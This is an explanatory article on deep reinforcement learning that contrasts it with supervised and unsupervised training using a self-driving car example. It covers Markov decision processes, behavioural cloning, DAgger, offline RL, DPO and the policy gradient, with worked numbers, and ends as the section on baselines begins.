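# Deep reinforcement learning and how it differs from supervised and unsupervised training

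## Three ways to train a neural network

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, a number called the reward measures how good the results are, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make actions with high rewards more likely. The two other main kinds of training start from existing data. Supervised learning fits a network to inputs paired with correct outputs, called labels. Unsupervised learning fits a network to data without added labels to capture the data's structure. Broadly defined, it includes self-supervised training, in which the targets come from the data itself, as when a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text.

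Deep reinforcement learning first became famous through its use in video games and the board game Go. It is now central to training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents.

### Networks, losses and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces another list of numbers, or a single number such as a steering angle. With random weights the output is useless, and training changes the weights until the output is useful.

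For that the engineer needs a measure of how bad the output is. This is the loss, a single number that is lower when the network does better. Calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose a little, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the step size. The computer repeats the step thousands or millions of times, usually on a small random batch of data each time. All three kinds of training use some version of this procedure, but they differ in where the data and the number to be improved come from.

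### One car, three kinds of training

Suppose the task is to keep a car in its lane using one forward-facing camera. The supervised solution is to copy a human driver. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a network to turn raw camera pixels directly into steering commands. Each training example was a single video frame paired with the driver's steering at that moment. A follow-up, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), gives the label as 1/r, where r is the turning radius, so driving straight is zero. A natural loss for such data is the average squared difference between the network's output and the label. If the human steered 0.02 and the network outputs 0.05, the output is 0.03 too high, and the gradient pushes it down towards 0.02. The steering labels were enough for the network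 to learn useful road features, although Bojarski and colleagues never explicitly trained it to detect the outline of a road.

Without the steering record, a network can still learn from the video. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: one compresses each image into a short code, and the other rebuilds the image from that code. The loss measures the difference between the original and the copy. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, whose loss has a second term that keeps the codes close to a simple probability distribution, on images from five episodes of random driving. It produces compact descriptions of road scenes but no steering commands. Kendall and colleagues also doubt that unsupervised encoding alone is enough to prepare a network for driving, because it lacks information about which parts of the image matter. For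 example, a loss that compares pixels gives a patch of sky as much weight as an equal patch of lane marking.

The third option is to let the network drive and give it a score for each drive. The same team put a small electric car on a 250-metre stretch of private road with a safety driver. The network received the camera image, speed and steering angle, and produced a new steering angle and a target speed. Nobody supplied correct angles. The reward was forward speed, and each drive ended when the safety driver took over, so the total reward equalled the distance covered without help. While the driver brought the car back to the middle of the road, the on-board computer ran 250 training steps, which took about 25 seconds.

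| Driving method | Training episodes | Training time | Metres per intervention in the test | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Reinforcement learning from raw pixels | 35 | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning from the autoencoder's code | 11 | 15 min | no intervention | 0 |

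The experiment was small. It used a single road with a speed limit of 10 km/h and compared the best run of each method. The 11 episodes also exclude the simulator trials that the team had already used to choose its settings. Still, in the last two rows, adding an unsupervised encoder, which cannot drive by itself, cut the number of scored drives by two thirds. The encoder had helped little in the simulator, where the scenery was simpler.

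After a drive that ends at 60 metres, the algorithm has much less information to learn from than NVIDIA's did. It has the total reward for the drive, but no record of which moment caused the failure or which steering angle would have kept the car in its lane.

### The vocabulary and the mathematics

In reinforcement learning, the agent is the learner that chooses actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes the car's motors and also the computation of the reward, because the reward defines the agent's task. An episode is one complete trial, here one drive. The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation, or state, s.

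The usual formal model is the Markov decision process, a tuple of five items:

(S, A, p, R, γ)

S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function p(s′|s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R is the reward function, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. The return from time t onward is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted:

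Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return from the start of an episode:

maximise over π: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The expectation E averages over everything random, both in the policy's choices and in the environment's responses.

In *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, Murphy (2024) gives two reasons to discount future rewards. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. It also favours earlier rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, the agent pursues only the immediate reward. 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives a horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. The car's discount factor of 0.9 gave a horizon of about ten steps. For tasks of known, finite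 length, γ can be 1.

A value function estimates the return to expect from a state, or from a particular action in that state:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]  and  Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

Both depend on the policy that the agent follows afterwards. For the car, V is essentially the average distance it will travel before the safety driver steps in. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward, as an example from Sutton and Barto shows. An agent wanders at random on a five-by-five grid and loses 1 point whenever it bumps into the edge. One square gives 10 points and sends the agent to the bottom edge. With γ = 0.9, the value of that square is only 8.8, because the agent tends to incur penalties afterwards. Another square gives 5 points and sends the agent to a safer place, and its value is 5.3.

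"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything that matters for the future. A single camera frame does not strictly meet this requirement, since a still image does not show speed. Kendall and colleagues added the measured speed and steering angle and accepted the result as a good enough approximation. A problem in which important facts stay hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

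One more formula in Murphy deserves attention. Leaving out the rewards, the probability that an episode runs through a given sequence of states and actions is

p₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states. The policy π stands inside the probability of the data. Change the weights, and the agent will meet different situations in the next episode. NVIDIA's network, by contrast, trained on frames from human driving, and those frames stayed the same however badly it steered.

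### The case for a third paradigm

Sutton and Barto argue that reinforcement learning is "a third machine learning paradigm", even though the division into labelled and unlabelled data may seem to leave no room for one. They give separate reasons for distinguishing it from supervised learning and from unsupervised learning.

Supervised learning uses instructive feedback, which gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. The label 0.02 is the same whether the network put out 0.05 or −3. Reinforcement learning uses evaluative feedback, which scores the action taken and depends entirely on it. A score of 60 metres applies only to the angles the network chose and does not show whether other angles would have done better or worse. A learner with only evaluative feedback therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain, which a learner with labels does not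 need to do.

Neither reinforcement learning nor unsupervised learning uses labels, but Sutton and Barto distinguish the two because reinforcement learning aims to maximise a reward rather than find hidden structure. Finding structure can help with that, as the autoencoder helped the car, but it does not solve the problem of choosing actions.

Researchers have often blurred the distinction between reinforcement learning and supervised learning. In the early 1960s Frank Rosenblatt, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff described their neural networks in the language of reward and punishment, though the systems they studied were supervised. Some later textbooks applied "trial and error" to any network that corrects itself from examples. Sutton and Barto object that a network with an error signal already has the right answer to compare its output with. They claim only that the two kinds of feedback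 are distinct in their pure forms, and practical systems mix them.

### What "deep" adds

None of these definitions requires a neural network. If there are few states and actions, a computer can store the policy or the value function as a table with one entry per case, and much of the classical theory assumes such a table. Larger problems have too many states for this. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, and a camera can produce more distinct images than any memory could store. Deep reinforcement learning keeps the same equations and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it in its chapter on the subject, replaces exact tables with function approximation. A neural network represents the policy, the value function or both, and its output for a new state draws on what it learned from similar ones.

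The three families differ in the training signal and the origin of the data, and the word "deep" does not refer to a special network design. NVIDIA's supervised driving network had five convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) followed by three fully connected ones. Kendall and colleagues' reinforcement learning network had four convolutional layers followed by a small fully connected one. An engineer could not tell from diagrams of the two networks which was trained with labels and which with rewards.

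### A short chronology

The idea behind reinforcement learning came from psychology. In 1911 Edward Thorndike stated the Law of Effect, which says that animals become more likely to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and less likely to repeat those followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine version, a "pleasure-pain system" that made random tentative choices, cancelled them on a pain signal and made them permanent on a pleasure signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie described a learner for noughts and crosses built from matchboxes. The matchboxes stored its policy as a table, with one box for each position and coloured beads for the possible moves. The player drew a bead at random to choose a move, and after the game added or removed beads according to the result.

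According to Sutton and Barto, genuine trial-and-error research then became rare for two decades, partly because researchers confused it with supervised learning. Harry Klopf revived it in the 1970s. Chris Watkins's Q-learning fully combined it with the mathematics of optimal control in 1989, and Gerry Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon brought the field wider attention in 1992. Sutton and Barto received the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their part in this work (Bista, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

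Deep reinforcement learning first became prominent through games. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), the surprise came in 2013, when a simple network learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels alone. Most games researchers at the time thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one. Experts had expected such a win to take at least another ten years.

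Researchers next applied reinforcement learning to language models. Here the state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and an episode, also called a rollout, is one full response or task attempt. In 2022 OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of responses supply the reward, to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT brought such models to the general public that November. Reasoning models, which appeared from 2024, write out long chains of intermediate steps, and much of their reward comes from checking the final result. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) credits OpenAI's o1, Kimi k1.5 and DeepSeek-R1 with establishing the approach. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning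 Language Models* (2026), OpenAI reported that it used ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o1's successor, o3, and still saw clear gains.

By 2026 developers were using reinforcement learning to train agents for long tasks that involve software tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a model family from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls reinforcement learning "the central training paradigm" for advancing large models, although it comes after several other stages of training. The larger model, which has about a trillion weights, first trained on 30 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, then on a mixture rich in examples of agents at work, and then briefly on example responses. Xiaomi then spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning, using about 25,000 rollouts for each update of the weights. During this stage the model's score on the coding benchmark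 DeepSWE rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

How much reinforcement learning can achieve in a language model depends on the earlier stages of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested this by training language models with 5 million to 1 billion weights to play chess, first on human games, then on written-out reasoning, and finally with rewards for solving puzzles. A model's loss at the end of the first, self-supervised stage was a good predictor of its playing strength after a given amount of reinforcement learning.

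Xiaomi's accounts also show how much it costs to produce training data rather than find them. Generating rollouts took 43.8% of the larger model's reinforcement learning budget and grading them took another 12.7%, so more than half the money went on making and scoring the data before they were used to update the model's weights.

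## Deciding whether a problem needs learning from reward

Producing training data by trial and error is expensive, so a developer should first check whether existing data is enough. In most cases, the developer can decide by asking four questions. Can anyone supply correct answers? If not, can someone at least score attempts? Do the learner's actions change the situations it faces next? Can it practise safely and cheaply?

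### The questions in order

Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, recommend supervised learning for tasks that people can do but cannot explain. For example, nobody can write down exact rules for reading handwriting, but almost anyone can label samples of it. Demonstrations can also capture details that would be hard to write into a reward, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from the robot learning survey *Physical AI* (2026).

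Other tasks are hard to do but easier to judge, which makes them candidates for reinforcement learning. Few people play chess at master level, and nobody can label the best action for a national power grid at every moment, but people can score the results of both. Some tasks are hard to score as well. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) points out that it is hard to design a reward for folding laundry or to measure whether someone enjoyed a video. Without answers or scores, a developer can still use unsupervised learning, for example to group videos by shared features, but that training has no built-in measure of success.

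A score alone does not make a full reinforcement learning problem. Much depends on whether the learner influences its own data, and whether its choices affect the situations that follow. Gilbert and colleagues compare several settings in these terms:

| Setting | What the learner receives | Does it influence which data it gets? | Do its choices change later situations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Labels for a fixed data set | No | No |
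| Online learning | The true label after each prediction | No | No |
| Active learning | Labels for the examples it asks about | Yes | No |
| Contextual bandit | A reward for the chosen action only | Yes | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Logged actions and rewards | No | Yes |
| Online reinforcement learning | A reward for each action it takes | Yes | Yes |

The answer is partly a design choice. A video site can treat each recommendation as a separate contextual bandit problem and ignore how today's video affects what the viewer will want tomorrow. Its engineers then have to write rules for novelty and diversity to keep the recommendations from becoming repetitive. An algorithm that does not plan across visits is also less able to manipulate a viewer over time, so the simpler framing is safer in this respect.

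The decision also depends on whether the agent can practice. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that trials are expensive in robotics, education and healthcare, and dangerous in healthcare and driving. To account for mistakes made during learning, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends measuring regret, the reward an agent loses by having to learn instead of acting optimally from the start. A simulator removes most of the danger, but someone has to build it, and the policy must then work outside it. If trials aren't an option, the developer can train the agent to copy an expert or to learn from records of past decisions.

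### Conversion works in one direction

A designer can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by hiding the label and giving the learner a reward equal to minus the loss. For example, if the correct steering label for a video frame is 0.02 and a network outputs 0.05, the squared error is 0.0009 and the reward is −0.0009. This reward does not show whether 0.05 was too high or too low, since a correct label of 0.08 would have produced the same reward. Barto and Dietterich see no clear reason to do this, because it makes the problem harder.

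They argue that the reverse is impossible in general. Their example is a person looking for a phone signal in an area with poor coverage. The caller walks around and watches the signal strength. Each reading shows how strong the signal is at the current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk. In a supervised version of the task, someone would tell the caller where reception is best in a set of sample areas.

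In symbols, the caller wants the location x\* that maximises an unknown function R(x). It is easy to write down a loss for each location:

L(x) = R(x\*) − R(x)

This is the signal lost by standing at x instead of at the best spot, x\*. Computing it requires knowing x\*, which is the spot we are trying to find.

A more promising idea is to record the signal at several spots, train a network to predict it, and go where the prediction is highest. This can still fail because supervised training minimizes error across all the spots. Suppose the true strengths at three spots are 1, 4 and 5. If a model predicts 1, 5 and 4, its total squared error is 2, but the caller would go to the wrong spot. The caller would go to the right one with a model that predicts 0, 0 and 1, even though its total squared error is 33.

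A learner searching for the best option also has to use some of its trials on inferior ones, because it can't recognise the best option without comparing it with others. Someone looking for Adam Smith in a phone book can stop at the name, but someone looking for the better signal of two spots has to try both.

Barto and Dietterich extend the argument to tasks with a sequence of decisions. These tasks also lack labelled correct actions and a fixed distribution of data, and the learner must also deal with the consequences of its own mistakes. This is a problem even when a perfect teacher has labelled every recorded situation.

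### Why copying an expert can fail

Behavioural cloning is supervised learning from demonstrations. The network trains to give a high probability to the action a that the expert took in each recorded situation s:

L(θ) = −E[log π(a|s)]

NVIDIA's steering network is an example of cloning, though with numerical steering labels a squared error can replace the logarithm.

Barto and Dietterich describe how a driving policy cloned from a human can crash. A good human driver never lets the right-hand wheels leave the road, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back. If the clone makes a small error near the edge and its wheels leave the road, nothing in its training covers the situation, and its next action may make matters worse. Even a policy that is right in 99.99% of the expert's situations can fail this way. ALVINN, an early neural network driver, dealt with the problem by training on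 synthetic examples, including some of a car far off the road.

Long tasks leave more room for such failures. If a policy errs at 1% of steps, independently each time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. It gets only one of those 100 steps wrong on average if it recovers from each error at once, but a policy that never recovers also gets every later step wrong, so the number of mistakes grows much faster than the length of the task. With an error rate of 0.1%, a policy that never recovers gets about 5 steps wrong on average in a task of 100 steps and about 19 in a task of 200.

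Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this growth:

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost over T steps, π\* is the expert's policy, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, measured in situations that the expert meets. The bound holds because the clone has T chances to make an error, each with probability ε, and one error can add cost to at most T steps. This is a worst case, but some tasks reach it.

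### Asking the expert again

If the demonstrations lack examples of recovery, the developer can collect some. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a policy on the demonstrations. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. The developer retrains the policy on all the examples, old and new, and repeats the cycle.

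After enough rounds, the best of these policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε + constant

where ε is now the error of the best single policy on the situations gathered over all the rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. On a wide road u is small, since a good driver can correct a drift within seconds, and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. On a cliff edge a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive. Then u is about as large as T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning.

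The proof also requires that the expert be available throughout, that the number of rounds grow roughly with uT, and that the average loss during training approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Ross and colleagues guarantee this last property for strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point. Neural networks generally do not have such losses, so the bound is only a guide for them.

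DAgger worked well in two video games with simple linear controllers. In Super Tux Kart, the controller used an image of 25 by 19 pixels to steer a kart round a track floating in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps from the human expert, because the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's controller learned to get free once its data included moments when Mario was stuck.

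In DAgger, the learner generates its own situations, as in reinforcement learning, but receives a correct action for each, as in supervised learning. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes DAgger as a standard way to reduce compounding errors. Its main drawback is that it takes an expert's time, and in many applications nobody can label situations on demand.

### When cloning is good enough

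*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes cloning as poorly suited to long tasks because errors compound. However, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with the logarithmic loss given above, the number of demonstrations cloning needs grows only linearly with the length of the task, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the network can represent the expert's policy and uses the same weights at every time step. If the expert's actions are partly random, the number can grow quadratically.

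This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which gives the most performance a policy can lose at a known error rate per step. Foster and colleagues instead ask how many complete demonstrations a learner needs, and a longer demonstration contains more information. Foster and colleagues also cloned an expert policy for a simulated walking robot, with episodes of 50 to 500 steps. After they scaled the rewards to be comparable across episode lengths, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with episode length.

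The condition most likely to fail is that the network can represent the expert's behavior. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it can't, errors can grow with the length of the task for any method that simply adds up a loss at each step, including methods that query the expert as they learn.

A common reason for a mismatch is that the expert has information the learner lacks. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that had access to the exact state of a simulated body, then trained policies that saw only the last three observations to imitate them. Their theory predicts that imitation can compete with reinforcement learning when movements are predictable. In the experiments, imitation became less competitive as random motor noise increased. Another weakness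 of imitation here is that an expert who already knows everything never demonstrates how to look for information.

The old bound helps little with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm. A copied movement almost never matches the expert's exactly, so nearly every step counts as an error. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that in the worst case small errors compound exponentially, as 2 to the power of the number of steps. Predicting several actions at once, or action chunking, reduces the compounding.

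These are mostly worst cases, and cloning sometimes works better in practice. *Physical AI* reports that training on human demonstrations has solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the comparison failed. It recommends checking the coverage of the data and the details of training before blaming supervised learning for a failure. A firmer limit is that a perfect copy of an expert is only as good as the expert. TD-Gammon instead learned backgammon from the results of games, and human experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its policy.

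### Learning from records

Offline reinforcement learning starts from a log of situations, actions and rewards and looks for a policy that earns more reward than the one that produced the log. Levine and colleagues explain that an ordinary off-policy algorithm reuses old data but also keeps collecting more, while an offline algorithm does not act until training is over.

Suppose a hospital has years of treatment records. Cloning would reproduce what its doctors usually did, while offline reinforcement learning would try to estimate which of their choices led to better results. But offline learning cannot test its conclusions. If no doctor ever gave a high dose in a mild case, the value function will still output an estimate for it, which may be far too high. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to pick overestimated actions. In online training, the agent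 would try the action and discover the mistake. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the actions in the data or lower the value estimates.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) did not use a value function. They wrote each logged episode as a sequence of returns still to come, states and actions. A transformer, the network design behind most language models, learned to predict each action from what preceded it, with an ordinary supervised loss. To use the model, an operator specifies a high target return, and the model produces actions that accompanied similar returns in the data. After every step, the program subtracts the reward just earned from the target. *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023) traces treating reinforcement learning as supervised learning to work by Schmidhuber in 2019.

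Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on nine data sets of simulated movement, where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-learning, a leading offline method that lowers its value estimates, averaged 63.9, and plain cloning averaged 46.4. On four Atari games, Decision Transformer did better than Conservative Q-learning on Breakout and Seaquest, slightly worse on Pong, and much worse on Qbert, where it scored 15 to Conservative Q-learning's 104.

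Part of its advantage over cloning seems to come from favouring good episodes. When data were plentiful, Chen and colleagues found that cloning only the best episodes could match or beat other offline methods. But the right cut-off for choosing those episodes varied, and they could find it only by running the policies in the environment.

Asking for a high return can also go wrong when outcomes depend on luck. For example, a log might contain a safe action that always earns 5 and a gamble that earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every episode with a return of 10 contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 will gamble, although the gamble earns only 1 on average. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names a different problem, stitching, as the method's central limitation. Stitching means joining the good start of one episode to the good end of another.

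Decision Transformer is weak evidence against Barto and Dietterich. Its loss is supervised, but its labels are actions that an earlier policy took, good or bad, and it needs the rewards to distinguish between them. In the Atari experiments, those actions came from an agent that had learned by trial and error.

### Text and preferences

Language model training also fits more than one category. It counts as self-supervised, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioural cloning, with the people who wrote the training text as the experts. The model always continues human text in training but continues its own in use, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

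Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a harder case. The usual way to learn from human preferences has two stages. A reward model first learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and π₀ is the model before this training. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the penalty for moving.

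DPO replaces both stages with one loss. The policy that maximises the expression above has a known form: it multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Turning that formula round gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

A standard model of choice says that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The term that depends only on x cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

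L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)])

for a pair in which people preferred y₁. Gradient descent on this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the original model.

DPO's procedure is supervised learning, because the pairs are fixed and the model generates nothing during training. But its objective comes from reinforcement learning, and its data show only which of two responses was better. Even the better response may be far from the best possible one. As in offline reinforcement learning, the model may also start to favour responses unlike any in the data, and unless someone collects new comparisons, training provides no information about how people would judge them.

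### Where the boundary lies

One way to handle such cases is to define reinforcement learning by the problem, as the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* does when it calls it "a class of problems, rather than … a set of techniques". On this view, Decision Transformer applies a supervised technique to a reinforcement learning problem. Supervised and reinforcement learning techniques also overlap. Temporal-difference learning, a core method of reinforcement learning, trains a value function on pairs of states and target values, much as supervised learning would. However, the learner computes the targets from its own later estimates, and the states it trains on change with its policy.

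Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Converge to Surprise*, classify algorithms by how they search. They call a method explorative if it compares the results of several random changes before deciding how to update the model, and exploitative otherwise. They count reinforcement learning as explorative and diffusion models, which generate images, as exploitative. But their own method for sorting unlabelled images is also explorative, even though it involves no sequence of actions in an environment. Their classification therefore doesn't determine whether a task calls for reward.

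Barto and Dietterich qualify their own division. They acknowledge that researchers disagree, doubt that strict definitions are useful, and concede that modern methods can "significantly blur some of these distinctions, or even render them irrelevant".

The definition by problem is more useful to a developer, because choosing a supervised algorithm does not remove a feedback loop. Gilbert and colleagues describe a video site whose model learns that a celebrity in the thumbnail predicts clicks. Makers of poor videos respond by adding celebrities to their thumbnails, the prediction stops working, and the site retrains the model. Each round of training is supervised, yet the deployed model changes the data for the next. Gilbert and colleagues suggest viewing companies' use of such models as "human-driven RL", with engineers doing part of the learning algorithm's work.

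## Turning rewards into changes to the network

With labels, the loss is a formula containing the network's output, so calculus directly gives the gradient used to update the weights. A reward usually has no such formula. When a safety driver takes the wheel, or a program runs a model's code against tests, the result is a number with no derivative. Deep reinforcement learning has two main ways to learn from such rewards. Policy gradient methods make actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed them. Value methods train a network to predict returns and then choose the actions with the highest predicted returns. Many modern algorithms combine the two.

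### Two averages

For language models, *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the supervised and reinforcement learning objectives in nearly matching form. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues a pretrained model's training on example responses, minimises the behavioural cloning loss

L(θ) = E[−log π(y\*|x)], averaged over pairs (x, y\*) in a fixed data set

Here x is a prompt and y\* is the example response. Reinforcement learning maximises

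J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], averaged over prompts x and over responses y that the policy π generates

In the supervised loss, the data are fixed and the weights θ appear inside the brackets, in π. Nothing inside the brackets in J depends on θ, because a given response earns the same reward whatever the weights are, so the weights affect J only by changing which responses the model produces.

### The policy gradient

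The algorithm needs the gradient of J, the direction in which to move the weights to raise the average reward. For a single prompt, J is a sum over every possible response:

J(θ) = Σ π(y) r(y)

Only π depends on the weights, so

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

No computer can add up this sum. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. But if the sum were an average over the policy's own responses, a sample of them would be enough to estimate it. The log-derivative identity puts it in that form. The derivative of log π is ∇π/π, and therefore

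∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y)

Substituting this into the sum gives the policy gradient:

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

The algorithm can now generate some responses, find the direction that makes each one more likely, multiply that direction by its reward, and average the results. This does not require the derivative of the reward.

The same steps work for a whole episode. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradients are zero. Kendall and colleagues' car could learn without any equations for tyres or motors for this reason. What remains is one term, ∇log π(a|s), for each action. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the algorithm multiplies its term by the return from that step onward:

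θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where α is the step size. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Sutton and Barto explain why the update contains ∇log π, which is ∇π divided by π, and not simply ∇π. A policy tries its favourite actions more often, so they also receive more updates. Without the division, a frequent action could win even if its return were not the highest.

### Supervised fine-tuning in the same form

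The direction in which SFT moves the weights is

−∇L = E[1 × ∇log π(y\*|x)], averaged over the demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the policy gradient with a constant reward of 1, using someone else's responses instead of the policy's own. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT this way, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds that every token in a demonstration receives the same positive credit, whether the token is good or bad. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes SFT as off-policy learning because the responses come from outside the current policy.

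The origin of the responses matters a great deal here. If a policy generated its own responses and each one earned a reward of 1, the average update would be zero:

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once. The network learns from the choice of demonstrations in SFT and from the differences between rewards in reinforcement learning.

*GFT* (2026) expresses SFT as on-policy learning by using importance sampling, which reweights samples from one distribution so that their average matches another. The policy generates responses, and the reward is 1/π(y\*|x) if a response is identical to the demonstration and zero otherwise. If the model gives the demonstration a probability of one in a million, the reward for generating it is a million. The update equals the SFT update on average, but the procedure would be impractical because the model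 would have to generate about a million responses to produce the demonstration once. SFT avoids this sampling by training on the demonstration directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has three actions, which pay 1, 10 and 0. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

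All the logits start at zero, so each action has a probability of 1/3. The gradient of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) for the logit of the chosen action a, and −π(k) for the logit of any other action k.

A supervised learner with the label "action 2" changes its logits in the direction (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). This direction is correct every time, and computing it doesn't require the rewards for the other actions.

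A reinforcement learner has to sample an action and multiply the gradient by the reward. If it samples action 1, it receives a reward of 1 and moves in the direction (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). This update favours action 1, even though its reward is only a tenth of the best action's. With a step size of 0.1, the probability of action 1 rises from 33.3% to 35.6%, and that of action 2 falls to 32.2%.

| Action sampled | Reward | Direction for the logits | Direction after subtracting 3.67 from the reward |
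|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) | (−1.78, 0.89, 0.89) |
| 2 | 10 | (−3.33, 6.67, −3.33) | (−2.11, 4.22, −2.11) |
| 3 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (1.22, 1.22, −2.44) |
| Average | 3.67 | (−0.89, 2.11, −1.22) | (−0.89, 2.11, −1.22) |

The average over the three equally likely samples, (−0.89, 2.11, −1.22), is correct: it makes action 2 more likely and actions 1 and 3 less likely, with the largest decrease for action 3. But the learner sees one sample at a time, and the individual directions vary widely around the average. The variance of the gradient estimate, measured here as the mean squared distance between a single direction and the average, is 15.7. Taking more samples for each update reduces the variance. A smaller step size leaves it unchanged but limits how far each noisy estimate moves the weights, and both methods slow training.

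### Baselines

A cheaper remedy is to subtract a number b, the baseline, from every reward:

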